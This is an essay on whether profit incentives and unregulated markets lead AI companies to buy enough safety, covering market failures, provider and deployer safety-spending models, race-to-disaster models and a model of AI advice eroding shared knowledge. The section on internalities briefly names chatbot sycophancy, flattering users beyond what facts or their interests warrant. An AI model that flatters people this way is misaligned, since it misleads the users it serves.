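# Profit Incentives in AI Deployment: Can Unregulated Markets Serve Human Flourishing?

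## The question and the economics behind it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) decide how much to spend on preventing harm from their systems. A company can test a model for longer before releasing it, employ people to look for misuse, or drop a feature that keeps users online longer than is good for them. Each of these is a safeguard, meaning something a company pays for, or gives up revenue for, to reduce harm from its AI. Managers may care about safety for its own sake, but a company that has to earn a return will mostly adopt safeguards that are profitable.

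Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Some think it leaves too few safeguards, because much of the harm falls on people who are not customers, or on customers who do not notice it. They point to the erosion of shared knowledge, injury to users and bystanders, and environmental damage from running large data centres. Others think companies have enough reason to take care without special rules for AI, because a careless company loses customers to its rivals, loses lawsuits and pays more for insurance.

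The dispute is about unregulated markets, meaning markets with no AI-specific rules set in advance. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that contract law, criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) already apply to AI companies, so victims can seek compensation. But they think it is uncertain how well those laws fit, because a harm may be hard to trace to one design choice and several companies may share responsibility. Usually at least two companies are involved. A provider builds a model and sells access to it, and a deployer puts the model into a product, such as a tutoring app, for its own customers.

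### How prices steer companies, and where they fail

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used the example of tin to show how prices coordinate people who each know only a fragment of the whole. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. The same mechanism can supply safety without anyone ordering sellers to be careful. If hospitals want more accurate transcription software and can identify it, they will pay more for it, and the seller can use the extra revenue to offset the extra cost.

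This works as long as the price takes in the costs and benefits that matter. Economists know four conditions under which it does not.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. When a person pays for an image generator and uses it to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the buyer and seller are both satisfied, but the classmate is harmed. Bengio and colleagues use such non-consensual imagery as their example of a market failure, and add that companies have less reason to invest in prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

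A public good is something many people can use at once and few can be made to pay for. Shared knowledge is one example. Someone who answers a programming question on an open forum helps thousands of later readers who pay nothing, so people write fewer answers than readers would like. If a company's chatbot draws contributors away from the forum, the company does not have to compensate readers for the answers that go unwritten. Safety research has the same problem, because rivals can copy a published technique for free.

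*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines hidden quality using the example of used cars, where "lemons" are bad cars. In the example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because it drives out the better cars that remain. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which a buyer values at only three quarters of *p*, so no cars are sold.

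A deployer choosing between a carefully tested model and a careless one may be in the position of Akerlof's used-car buyer. Bengio and colleagues report that test scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and that developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves. A provider that spends more on testing may therefore be unable to charge more for its model. Unlike the car seller, an AI provider often does not know the quality of its own product. Akerlof listed institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. A guarantee could work even when the seller does not know the product's quality, because it moves the risk to the seller.

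The remaining condition concerns internalities, the harm people do to themselves because they misjudge a product or cannot resist it. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an internality as an externality within one person, and recounts an earlier experiment that isolates it. Volunteers had ten minutes to earn as much as they could by pressing either of two keys, at two cents a press. One key always brought the next turn two seconds sooner than the other, but the more often a volunteer had used it lately, the longer the waits became after either key. The best plan was to ignore the quick key altogether, but none of the 17 volunteers did so. Pressing only the quick key earned about two thirds as much as the best plan.

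In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the time participants in a 2020 experiment spent on social media, or 48 minutes a day. Of the about 2,000 American adults in the experiment, some were paid to use social media less and some received a tool for blocking their own apps. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks. They were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the apps were not chatbots. But any company that earns more the longer people stay profits from this kind of internality. The nearest equivalent in chatbots may be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant.

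### The returned share

A simple calculation shows how these failures affect a company's decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $4m and would prevent $10m of harm, a net gain to society of $6m. If the company bears only 30% of the harm, the safeguard saves it $3m, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the company doesn't buy it. If the company bears 50%, it saves $5m and buys the safeguard.

Call the fraction that comes back, whether as lost sales, damages, fines or insurance premiums, the returned share. A company interested only in profit buys a safeguard when

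returned share × harm prevented > cost of the safeguard,

which in this example means a returned share above 40%. The threshold moves with the safeguard. One that cost $1m and prevented the same $10m would be worth buying at anything over 10%. So a company with a low returned share does not go without safeguards. It buys the cheap and effective ones and leaves the expensive ones, and a list of the precautions it has taken says little about whether it has taken enough. The share can also exceed 100%. If customers desert a company over a scandal that did little damage, its managers may spend $12m to avoid $10m of harm, which is a waste too.

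The company cares about the share of a harm it expects to pay for. If a $10m harm has a one-in-five chance of ending in a court award for the full amount, and otherwise costs the company nothing, that share is 20%.

Competition, liability and insurance are all proposals for making companies bear a larger share of the harm they cause. Competition does this when customers who learn of a harm can take their business elsewhere, but its effect may differ along the supply chain. In Tsoy's (2026) mathematical model (*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*), competition generally leads deployers to spend more on safety, while the provider may still spend too little. Liability legally requires companies to pay damages after harm happens. In March 2026, a US decision held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms, and Allcott and colleagues count thousands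 of lawsuits making similar allegations. How much such suits can make companies bear depends on the liability rule and on whether the company can pay.

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium now, and an insurer can charge a careless company more. Companies may buy it voluntarily, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring those that build the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophe, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. Such a requirement would be an AI-specific rule, even though private insurers would do most of the enforcement, so it lies outside the unregulated market.

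### What "flourishing" could mean

Whether markets serve human flourishing depends partly on what flourishing is. One view is that people flourish when they get what they prefer. Economists measure this by consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Another view is that people flourish when they feel well and think their lives are going well, which researchers measure with surveys. A third view, associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, is based on capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as reasoning for themselves or taking part in public life.

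The first two standards give different results for social media. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50bn and more than $300bn of consumer surplus a year. They put the loss from people using social media more than they would choose in advance at roughly $20bn a year across all platforms. By the standard of preferences, this market is a large success despite that loss. Yet when the experimenters paid people to cut their use by 39%, overall well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The cut lasted only weeks, so the result cannot establish the effects of years of use.

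A product can give people what they want and make them happy while weakening their capabilities. A student might pay for a chatbot that writes all of his essays. He would get what he wanted and report being happy with it, but leave school unable to build an argument. The company would lose no sale and face no lawsuit, so the harm to him wouldn't reduce its profits. A rival that made the student do his own thinking would have to find someone, perhaps a parent, who valued that enough to pay for it.

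### Acemoglu's case against unregulated deployment

More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the economist Daron Acemoglu made an early and broad case against leaving AI to the market. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argued that if AI stayed unregulated and on its current path, it might damage competition, privacy and consumer choice, automate too much work, and degrade political discourse.

Most of the mechanisms are versions of the failures above. Data sharing creates an externality, because when one person hands over data, a company also learns about that person's friends and about people who resemble them, none of whom agreed to it. Companies can also exploit internalities by using what they know to manipulate buyers. In a shorter version of the essay, Acemoglu mentions firms that estimate "prime vulnerability moments" and advertise impulse purchases during them. The argument about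 jobs is different. Where wages are higher than what the labour costs society, a company can gain by automating even if the machine is no more productive, because it captures money that used to go to workers. Acemoglu thought it "naïve" to expect unregulated markets to make the right trade-offs here, and did not expect breaking up the large technology companies to be enough, since a larger number of companies might all adopt the same business model. He proposed setting precautionary rules in advance to slow the use of AI where its harms would be hard to reverse, with political discourse a prime candidate.

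Acemoglu's essay is an argument about what could happen. He acknowledged that there was "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial", but thought they were worth understanding before they became harder or impossible to reverse. He focused mainly on companies that make money from advertising and data. Companies that rely on subscriptions have somewhat different reasons to keep their users happy, but his reasoning about automation does not depend on how a company makes its money.

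### The classical case for markets

Much older work explains why markets might cope. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a company would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. In their model, a company can cheat once by selling poor goods at the price of good ones. Every buyer then finds out and never again buys anything from it whose quality is hard to check. The company's reputation therefore works like a bond that it forfeits by cheating. But if competition has driven the price down to the cost of producing good quality, the company has no future profit to lose, so cheating pays even though everyone will find out. At an interest rate of 5%, the company stays honest as long as one round of cheating would earn less than 21 times the profit from one honest round.

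That threshold is high, which suggests that an established AI company with a profitable future has a lot to lose by cheating. It is much lower for a company that needs money soon. A company that is short of cash, and values the future as if the interest rate were 50%, will cheat for any gain over three times its honest profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes many leading AI companies as startups running enormous losses and under pressure to survive. The model also assumes that buyers discover the cheating and know whom to blame. Even then, the incentive to be honest protects only buyers, because a company can keep every promise to its customers while they use its product to harm someone else.

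*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the classical answer to harm to outsiders, which is bargaining. A rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, and he forgoes that money if he does. Either way the steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if it is worth more. The law therefore changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

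The result holds if bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". A town and the owner of a proposed data centre can at least negotiate, but the classmate in the faked pictures had no chance to negotiate with the company that made the image generator, and had probably never heard of it. Coase thought government rules were most likely to help in cases like factory smoke, where many people are affected and private deals would cost too much, though he warned that regulators are fallible and open to political pressure.

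Hayek gives a reason to doubt the regulator's knowledge as well. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about particular circumstances. The people on the spot have it, and it is lost when an official turns it into statistics. A teacher knows better than any agency whether a tutoring app suits her class. However, Hayek allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command scientific knowledge best, and whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon looks more like a scientific question. Prices also can't convey costs they don't include. His argument therefore counts heavily against detailed central rules about how to build or use AI, but much less against making companies pay for the damage they do.

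Coase believed that economists and policy-makers generally overestimated the advantages of regulation. He added that this belief, even if correct, could not show where to draw the line between market and government. He thought that would require a detailed study of the results of each way of handling a harm.

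## Models of how much safety competing companies buy

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how competition affects safety spending when companies care only about profit. The models disagree. In some, rivalry makes companies spend more on safety than they would choose as a group, while in others it makes them take risks that could end in disaster. The results depend on the models' assumptions, so it matters which assumptions lead to each result and how well they fit AI.

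### One provider and several deployers

Tsoy models the everyday end of the AI business. The example is a group of travel agencies that compete for the same customers and could each put a chatbot on their website. The chatbot saves staff time, but it may also give bad legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. All the agencies would use a model from the same provider. Events happen in this order:

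1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model, measured in pieces of training data.
2. Each deployer (here, each agency) bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

At every step each company maximises its own profit and foresees what will follow.

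A deployer's cost per sale has two parts. One is what a sale would cost if the model were perfectly trained. The other is the expected cost of accidents, which falls as safety data accumulates:

accident cost per sale = b / K^β

K is the total safety data behind the deployer's chatbot, from both the provider and the deployer. Before anyone adds safety training, K is 1 and the accident cost per sale is b. β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves them. Tsoy takes this relationship from scaling laws, which describe how the errors of AI models fall smoothly as training data grows. The provider's data is less relevant to travel than an agency's own, so it adds less to K.

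### How much a deployer spends

Let A be the profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, and let λ be the price of one more piece of safety data. An extra piece lowers the accident cost per sale by about βb/K^(β+1), and multiplying by A turns that into profit. The deployer keeps adding data until the gain has fallen to λ, which happens when K reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

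If the provider has supplied less than this much, the deployer makes up the difference; otherwise it adds nothing. When β is 1, the formula is a square root, so if accidents cost the deployer four times as much, its safety level only doubles.

Competition enters through A:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

Here m is the number of deployers, M is the number of customers, and q is how much each deployer would sell to each customer if the model were perfectly trained. The symbol γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how alike the deployers' products are. When it is close to 1, customers switch easily.

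To judge whether k_m is too high or too low, Tsoy replaces A in the same formula with the gain to a wider group. For all the companies together the gain is

A_ind = 2Mq / (2 + γ(m − 1)),

and if customers' gains from lower prices and larger sales count too, it is

A_mw = (3 + γ(m − 1))Mq / (2 + γ(m − 1)).

Tsoy calls this last standard market welfare.

With four deployers, similar products and β = 1 (m = 4, γ = 0.8), A is 1.36Mq, A_ind is 0.45Mq and A_mw is 1.23Mq. A is three times A_ind, so k_m is √3, or 1.73, times the level that is best for the industry. A is also 1.11 times A_mw, so k_m is 1.05 times the market-welfare optimum. With two deployers and less similar products (m = 2, γ = 0.5), A is 1.07Mq, A_ind is 0.80Mq and A_mw is 1.40Mq. The deployers still spend more than is best for the industry, but k_m is only 0.87 times the market-welfare optimum.

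The reason is easier to see in dollars. When a deployer has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it sells more, partly by taking customers from rivals. The table follows one dollar the deployer earns this way.

| | Four deployers, γ = 0.8 | Two deployers, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer gains | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Rivals lose | $0.67 | $0.25 |
| Customers gain | $0.57 | $0.56 |
| Total gain | $0.90 | $1.31 |
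| Safety level compared with the industry optimum | 73% above | 15% above |
| Safety level compared with the market-welfare optimum | 5% above | 13% below |

In the crowded market, two thirds of the deployer's reward for spending on safety is profit taken from its rivals. The companies would earn more if they all agreed to spend less on safety, but each gains by spending more. In the market of two, the deployer takes less from its rival and more of the benefit goes to customers, who don't pay for all of it, so the deployer spends too little. Two deployers always spend less than the market-welfare optimum in this model, however similar their products are. Four spend more than the optimum only if γ is above two thirds.

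Adding competitors can make products less safe in this model. If two more agencies enter a market of two, with γ at 0.8 throughout, each agency's safety level falls by about 15%, because each sells less and so has less to gain from lower costs. The level that is best for the industry as a whole falls by 36%. Deployers in a crowded market spend more on safety than a cartel of the same size would, but a customer may still be better protected in a market with fewer sellers.

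### Why the provider may spend too little

In the main version of the model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents and invests in safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model. But it pays for safety training before it negotiates the fee, so the deployers can then bargain for a share of the benefit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider pays the whole cost of its safety work and receives half of its value to the deployers. It invests even less if it charges by use. The deployers might all be better off paying for more safety training, but each bargains separately with the provider.

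The provider's underspending does not always make the product less safe. If deployers top up the provider's work, they bring the total to k_m whatever the provider does. The underspending then wastes money, because several deployers each pay for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. But the provider's data becomes more valuable as the number of deployers grows, and eventually the provider may do all the safety work itself, with nobody making up for its underspending. In the market of four, the safety level is 18% below the market-welfare optimum if bargaining power is equal, β is 1, and the provider's data counts only as its square root.

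Tsoy argues that competition between providers would mainly lower fees and leave safety spending unchanged, provided that deployers find it costly to switch. Deployers who instead rely on a free model that they can download and run themselves generally end up with less safety, because no provider is adding training that benefits them all.

### What the welfare measure leaves out

Market welfare includes profits, prices and quantities, but not the direct harm that accidents do to customers. If a traveller loses a refund because of a chatbot's bad advice, that loss is included only to the extent that it costs the agency something. The finding that four similar deployers spend 5% too much on safety therefore depends on leaving out most of what people usually mean by harm.

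In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to customers that companies do not compensate. If safety training can prevent that harm, the optimal level of safety rises. In the market of four, 14 cents of uncompensated harm is enough to turn overspending on safety into underspending, for every dollar that preventable accidents cost a deployer. The model omits harm to bystanders, which could be added in the same way.

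Counting harm can also lower the optimal amount of safety training if most of the harm comes from accidents that training cannot prevent. A safer chatbot lowers costs, so agencies sell more, and more sales bring more of these accidents. This result is correct within the model but odd in practice, since the sensible response to a product with many unpreventable accidents is probably to sell less of it.

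In another appendix, the provider is liable too. New liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, liability mostly reduces profits, and the companies have less reason to invest in anything. Moving part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the deployers for its share. This is Coase's argument about the rancher and the farmer again, and it needs the same assumption that the parties can bargain freely. Here the provider and deployer negotiate over both the fee and the deployer's safety training.

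Two further assumptions limit what we can learn from the model about advanced AI. It excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that decline smoothly with more data. It also assumes that AI never gives one deployer enough of an advantage to drive the others out of the market.

### Races with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

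A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing to a successful rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all teams start at the same safety level. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε.

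- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* in either case and the team is better off by *e* if the AI is its own. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*.

Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives

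*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if μ is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With two teams, μ at 1 and *e* at 1, it is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. The extra teams make things worse because a team in a crowded race will probably lose if it is careful, so it risks little by being careless. Every team dreads the disaster, and they all still cut corners.

Adding teams can make a race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then skip precautions, and the winner of a crowded race is less likely to be weak. When capability matters far more than corner-cutting (μ is 5 and *e* is 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. When μ is 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. The effect of competition therefore depends on how much time a company can gain by skipping precautions, which varies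 with the technology. μ is high if a month of testing delays a release that took three years to build, but that month may decide the race if two companies are weeks apart.

The models differ on how knowing one another's progress can affect safety. In the two-team race above, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether the teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that ignorance was safest. But their teams choose a safety level only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research by any company adds to a risk of disaster that all of them share, and rivals observe one another's capabilities only after a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another model of this kind, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two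 companies to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy removes one reason to rush, but it also prevents a company from checking that its rival is holding back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also separates three influences on whether a company races: how heavily it discounts the future, how much of the danger falls on others, and how much it wants to take the prize from its rivals. Making companies pay for harm would weaken the second influence, but would not reduce their desire for the prize.

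### When outsiders share the loss

A company can impose too much risk on others even when it is not in a race. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a single company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend protecting it from hackers. Wider deployment makes the company more productive but also gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. The chance of a successful attack is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and security spending. The model applies to companies that give more capable AI wider access to their data and systems, without controls that would contain a breach.

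The company's own potential losses considerably reduce how much AI it deploys. In an illustration based on financial services, it deploys 1.84 units, compared with 4 if there were no cyber risk. In companies with high potential losses, better AI can even reduce deployment for a while, because the extra damage it could do outweighs the extra productivity.

But a breach at a bank also hurts its customers and business partners. If their losses are as large as the bank's own, the best level of deployment for everyone is 0.53 units. The bank deploys about three and a half times as much. It also spends 0.58 on security for each unit it deploys, when the best amount is 1.24. A regulator who could limit deployment but not raise the bank's security spending would have to cut deployment further, to 0.26 units.

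These figures are illustrative. Choi scaled the company's losses using IBM's data on the average cost of breaches in different industries, and assumed the losses to outsiders. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, because in this model a company that ignores part of the damage is never more cautious than one that counts all of it. The model includes no rival companies, but Choi notes that competition might push companies to adopt the most advanced systems even when a company on its own would keep the old one.

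### How a weak rule can backfire

When an unregulated market provides too little safety, a minimum standard could make things worse, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their simplest model, a provider builds an AI model to some level of safety and a single deployer then makes it safer. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

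Suppose the provider and the deployer split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, so safety reaches 0.50 and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach at least 0.49, the provider can stop spending on safety, because the deployer will do all the work rather than leave the market. Safety then falls to 0.49, the provider's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's falls to 0.005.

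A drop of 0.01 hardly matters, but weaker rules can reduce safety more. If the revenue split stays equal, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by about a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 cannot lower safety, because it requires the product to be safer than it was without the rule.

Rules for both companies work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the finished product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each had held back because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half the revenue. Each wants the other to do more but can't trust it to, so both have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A private contract could bind them in the same way if a court or an auditor could measure safety well enough to enforce it.

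Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The workings of the two models support this explanation. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a deployer under no rule adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider has done, so a provider that does less safety work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The rule protects the provider from that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, deployers already make up the shortfall, up to k_m, so a minimum below k_m changes nothing. The provider also negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it earns less if it has done less. A minimum above k_m raises safety, though a very strict one may make deployers give up on AI.

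Which description fits better probably depends on the harm. A travel agency can teach its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it has little chance of finding and removing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. It therefore cannot make up for a provider that is careless about that kind of danger.

### What decides whether competition helps

In Tsoy's formula for k_m, competition works through A, which is multiplied by b, the accident cost that falls on the deployer. If b is zero, so is the incentive to prevent accidents, however strong the competition. Competition can therefore strengthen a company's incentive to prevent harms that already cost it something, but not harms that fall entirely on others, such as the classmate in the faked pictures.

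The value of b also depends on whether buyers can see how safe a product is. Suppose an agency suffers only when an accident becomes known, and three quarters of accidents never do. Then b is a quarter of what it would be if every accident did, and with β at 1 the agency's safety level is half as high. Competition may then do harm, because through A companies gain from lower costs of every kind. A deployer whose accidents go unnoticed can undercut its rivals by skipping the training, and it gains more when customers switch easily to the cheaper product. This is Akerlof's used-car problem, except that sellers can also choose the quality of what they sell.

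How much more the winner gets than the losers matters most for providers at the frontier. In the race model, five teams with μ at 1 take full precautions if *e* is 0.2 or less, meaning a team that loses to a successful rival still gets at least 80% of what it would have got by winning. At an *e* of 1, the same five teams cause a disaster four times out of five. A market in which several companies can make good profits is therefore much safer than one in which the first to reach some threshold takes nearly everything, even with the same number of companies. A provider may be in both kinds of market at once, selling its current model to deployers who would leave after a scandal while racing to finish the next one. A good record with the current model would then be weak evidence of how long it will test the next.

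## A model of AI use that erodes shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes harm from AI that gives good advice, whereas in the models so far, harm comes from AI that makes mistakes or causes a disaster. People who get good advice without working things out learn less, so they have less to pass on. Even if each person is right to take the advice, shared knowledge can shrink until the advice is useless.

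### Two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge is useful to many people, and many people build it up. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how shares and bonds work, and context-specific knowledge of how much risk he can bear and when he will need the money. The two kinds are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, just as observing a patient's symptoms closely doesn't help a doctor who has no idea what causes them.

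When people work to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and may also post an explanation on a forum. Like other contributions to a public good, the explanation mostly benefits others, so even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone.

In the model, AI advises users on their own situations. This advice replaces the part of the work that people did for their own benefit, so they put in less effort and general knowledge grows more slowly.

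In symbols, let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about her own situation. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher number means smaller errors. P(X) is the chance that her estimate of the general facts is close enough to be useful, and P(Y) is the same for her own situation. With effort e, her payoff is

A·P(X) + B·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α.

A and B are the values of general knowledge alone and of the combination. The last term is the cost of effort, and α is greater than 1. Y is the sum of what she knew already, what her effort adds (*ce*) and the accuracy of the AI (τ). She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains her:

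B·P(X)·c·P′(Y) = e^(α−1).

P′(Y) is the gain from slightly more precision, and this gain shrinks as Y grows. More accurate AI raises Y, so the left side falls and she puts in less effort. A loss of general knowledge lowers P(X), which also reduces her effort.

The next generation inherits general knowledge X′, given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + kNe) + s.

*N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *k* is how much each unit of effort adds. The term *s* measures how fast the world changes. New diseases and new software make old knowledge obsolete, so a society has to keep learning to stay as knowledgeable as it is.

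### From decline to collapse: a simplified example

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce this to a simpler equation, which with illustrative numbers becomes

G′ = 0.9G + 0.1e.

G is general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is its level one period later. Each period, a tenth of general knowledge goes out of date, and effort adds new knowledge. If effort is 0.8, general knowledge stays at 0.8.

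If AI leads people to cut their effort to 0.3, knowledge falls to 0.75 after one period, 0.60 after five and 0.47 after ten. It settles at 0.3, where effort adds 0.03 each period and 0.03 goes out of date. Knowledge doesn't collapse, because people keep making an effort of 0.3 however little they know.

Collapse requires effort that itself depends on G, so that people who know less also learn less. Suppose, again only for illustration, that

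e = aG²/(G² + 0.16),

where *a* is 1 without AI and lower with it. Without AI, knowledge can still rest at 0.8. It also has a tipping point at 0.2. Above that, it recovers to 0.8; below it, people learn too little to replace what goes out of date, and knowledge drains away to nothing. The table shows what happens when AI reduces effort by the same percentage at every level of knowledge.

| Cut in effort | Tipping point | Where knowledge settles, starting from 0.8 |
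|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 19% | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 21% | None | 0 |

A cut of 19% leaves more than half of the original knowledge in place, while a cut of 21% eventually destroys all of it. The early stages of a collapse might not look alarming. With a cut of 30%, knowledge is still at 0.62 after ten periods, higher than in the first example, where it never collapses. It drops to 0.3 after about 60 periods and keeps falling. Once it is below 0.2, even removing the AI would not bring it back.

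### When the full model collapses

In the full model, collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to a change in its reward. The elasticity equals 1/(α − 1). Halving the reward halves effort at an elasticity of 1 and cuts it to a sixteenth at an elasticity of 4.

Whether general knowledge recovers from a low level depends on whether the elasticity is below or above 4. When little general knowledge remains, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so if X halves, the necessary effort falls to a quarter. The effort people actually make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, halving X only halves their effort, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

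When the elasticity of effort is below the dividing line, more accurate AI lowers the level at which general knowledge settles, but any society that starts with some knowledge keeps some. Above the line, there can be two stable steady states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a society that starts below the tipping point between them ends up with none. More accurate AI lowers the high-knowledge steady state and raises the tipping point. Past a threshold of accuracy, the high-knowledge steady state disappears, and general knowledge vanishes no matter how much the society started with.

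The threshold elasticity of 4 changes if contributions to general knowledge do not fall in proportion to effort. Suppose that halving effort cuts contributions to a quarter, perhaps because writing things up is the first thing people stop doing when they learn less. An extension of the model implies that an elasticity above 2 is then enough for the trap to exist. If contributions fall more slowly than effort, the elasticity must be higher than 4.

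### Why welfare can rise and then fall

Suppose a decision succeeds only if a person is right about both the general facts and her own situation. Her chance of success is the probability that she is right about the first multiplied by the probability that she is right about the second. These made-up figures, which ignore the effort involved, show how better AI could first help and then harm her.

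| | Right about general facts | Right about own situation | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| Fairly accurate AI | 92% | 95% | 87% |
| Very accurate AI | 52% | 99.7% | 52% |

Making AI fairly accurate raises welfare, because advice improves a lot while general knowledge falls only a little. After that, advice has little room to improve, and each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare peaks at a single level of AI accuracy under a mild technical condition, and that when collapse is possible, the peak comes before the collapse threshold. They do not estimate where the peak is, so we cannot tell from the model whether today's AI has passed it.

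### Less precise advice, or better pooling

One remedy is to make AI advice less precise. If knowledge is already near the tipping point, a regulator would first suppress the advice so that people had to learn for themselves. Once knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow advice again but cap its precision at the level that maximizes welfare. Suppressing the advice fails if knowledge has fallen so far that it would vanish even without AI.

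The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through forums, open repositories and professional networks. In the model, this always raises welfare because it makes each person's effort useful to more people, and the resulting general knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn. But when pooling is already extensive, the AI accuracy society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people whose knowledge is pooled, so going from a million people to ten million raises it no more than going from 100,000 to a million.

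### How well the argument stands up

Kallel and El Louadi accept that the externality is real but object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. They expect it to vary between occupations, since licensing, reputation and the threat of lawsuits keep doctors and engineers learning. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that published the model, likewise says that AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training. An elasticity above 4 would be hard to reach in such work, and seems more plausible where learning is optional and nobody checks, as in home repair.

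Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing public contributions before and after different teams receive AI. They acknowledge that this would measure the short-run effect on sharing, not the elasticity in the model. A fall in sharing could also mean that people are reasoning in private chats and internal documents instead. Kallel and El Louadi say the decline of the programming forum Stack Overflow doesn't rule out this explanation.

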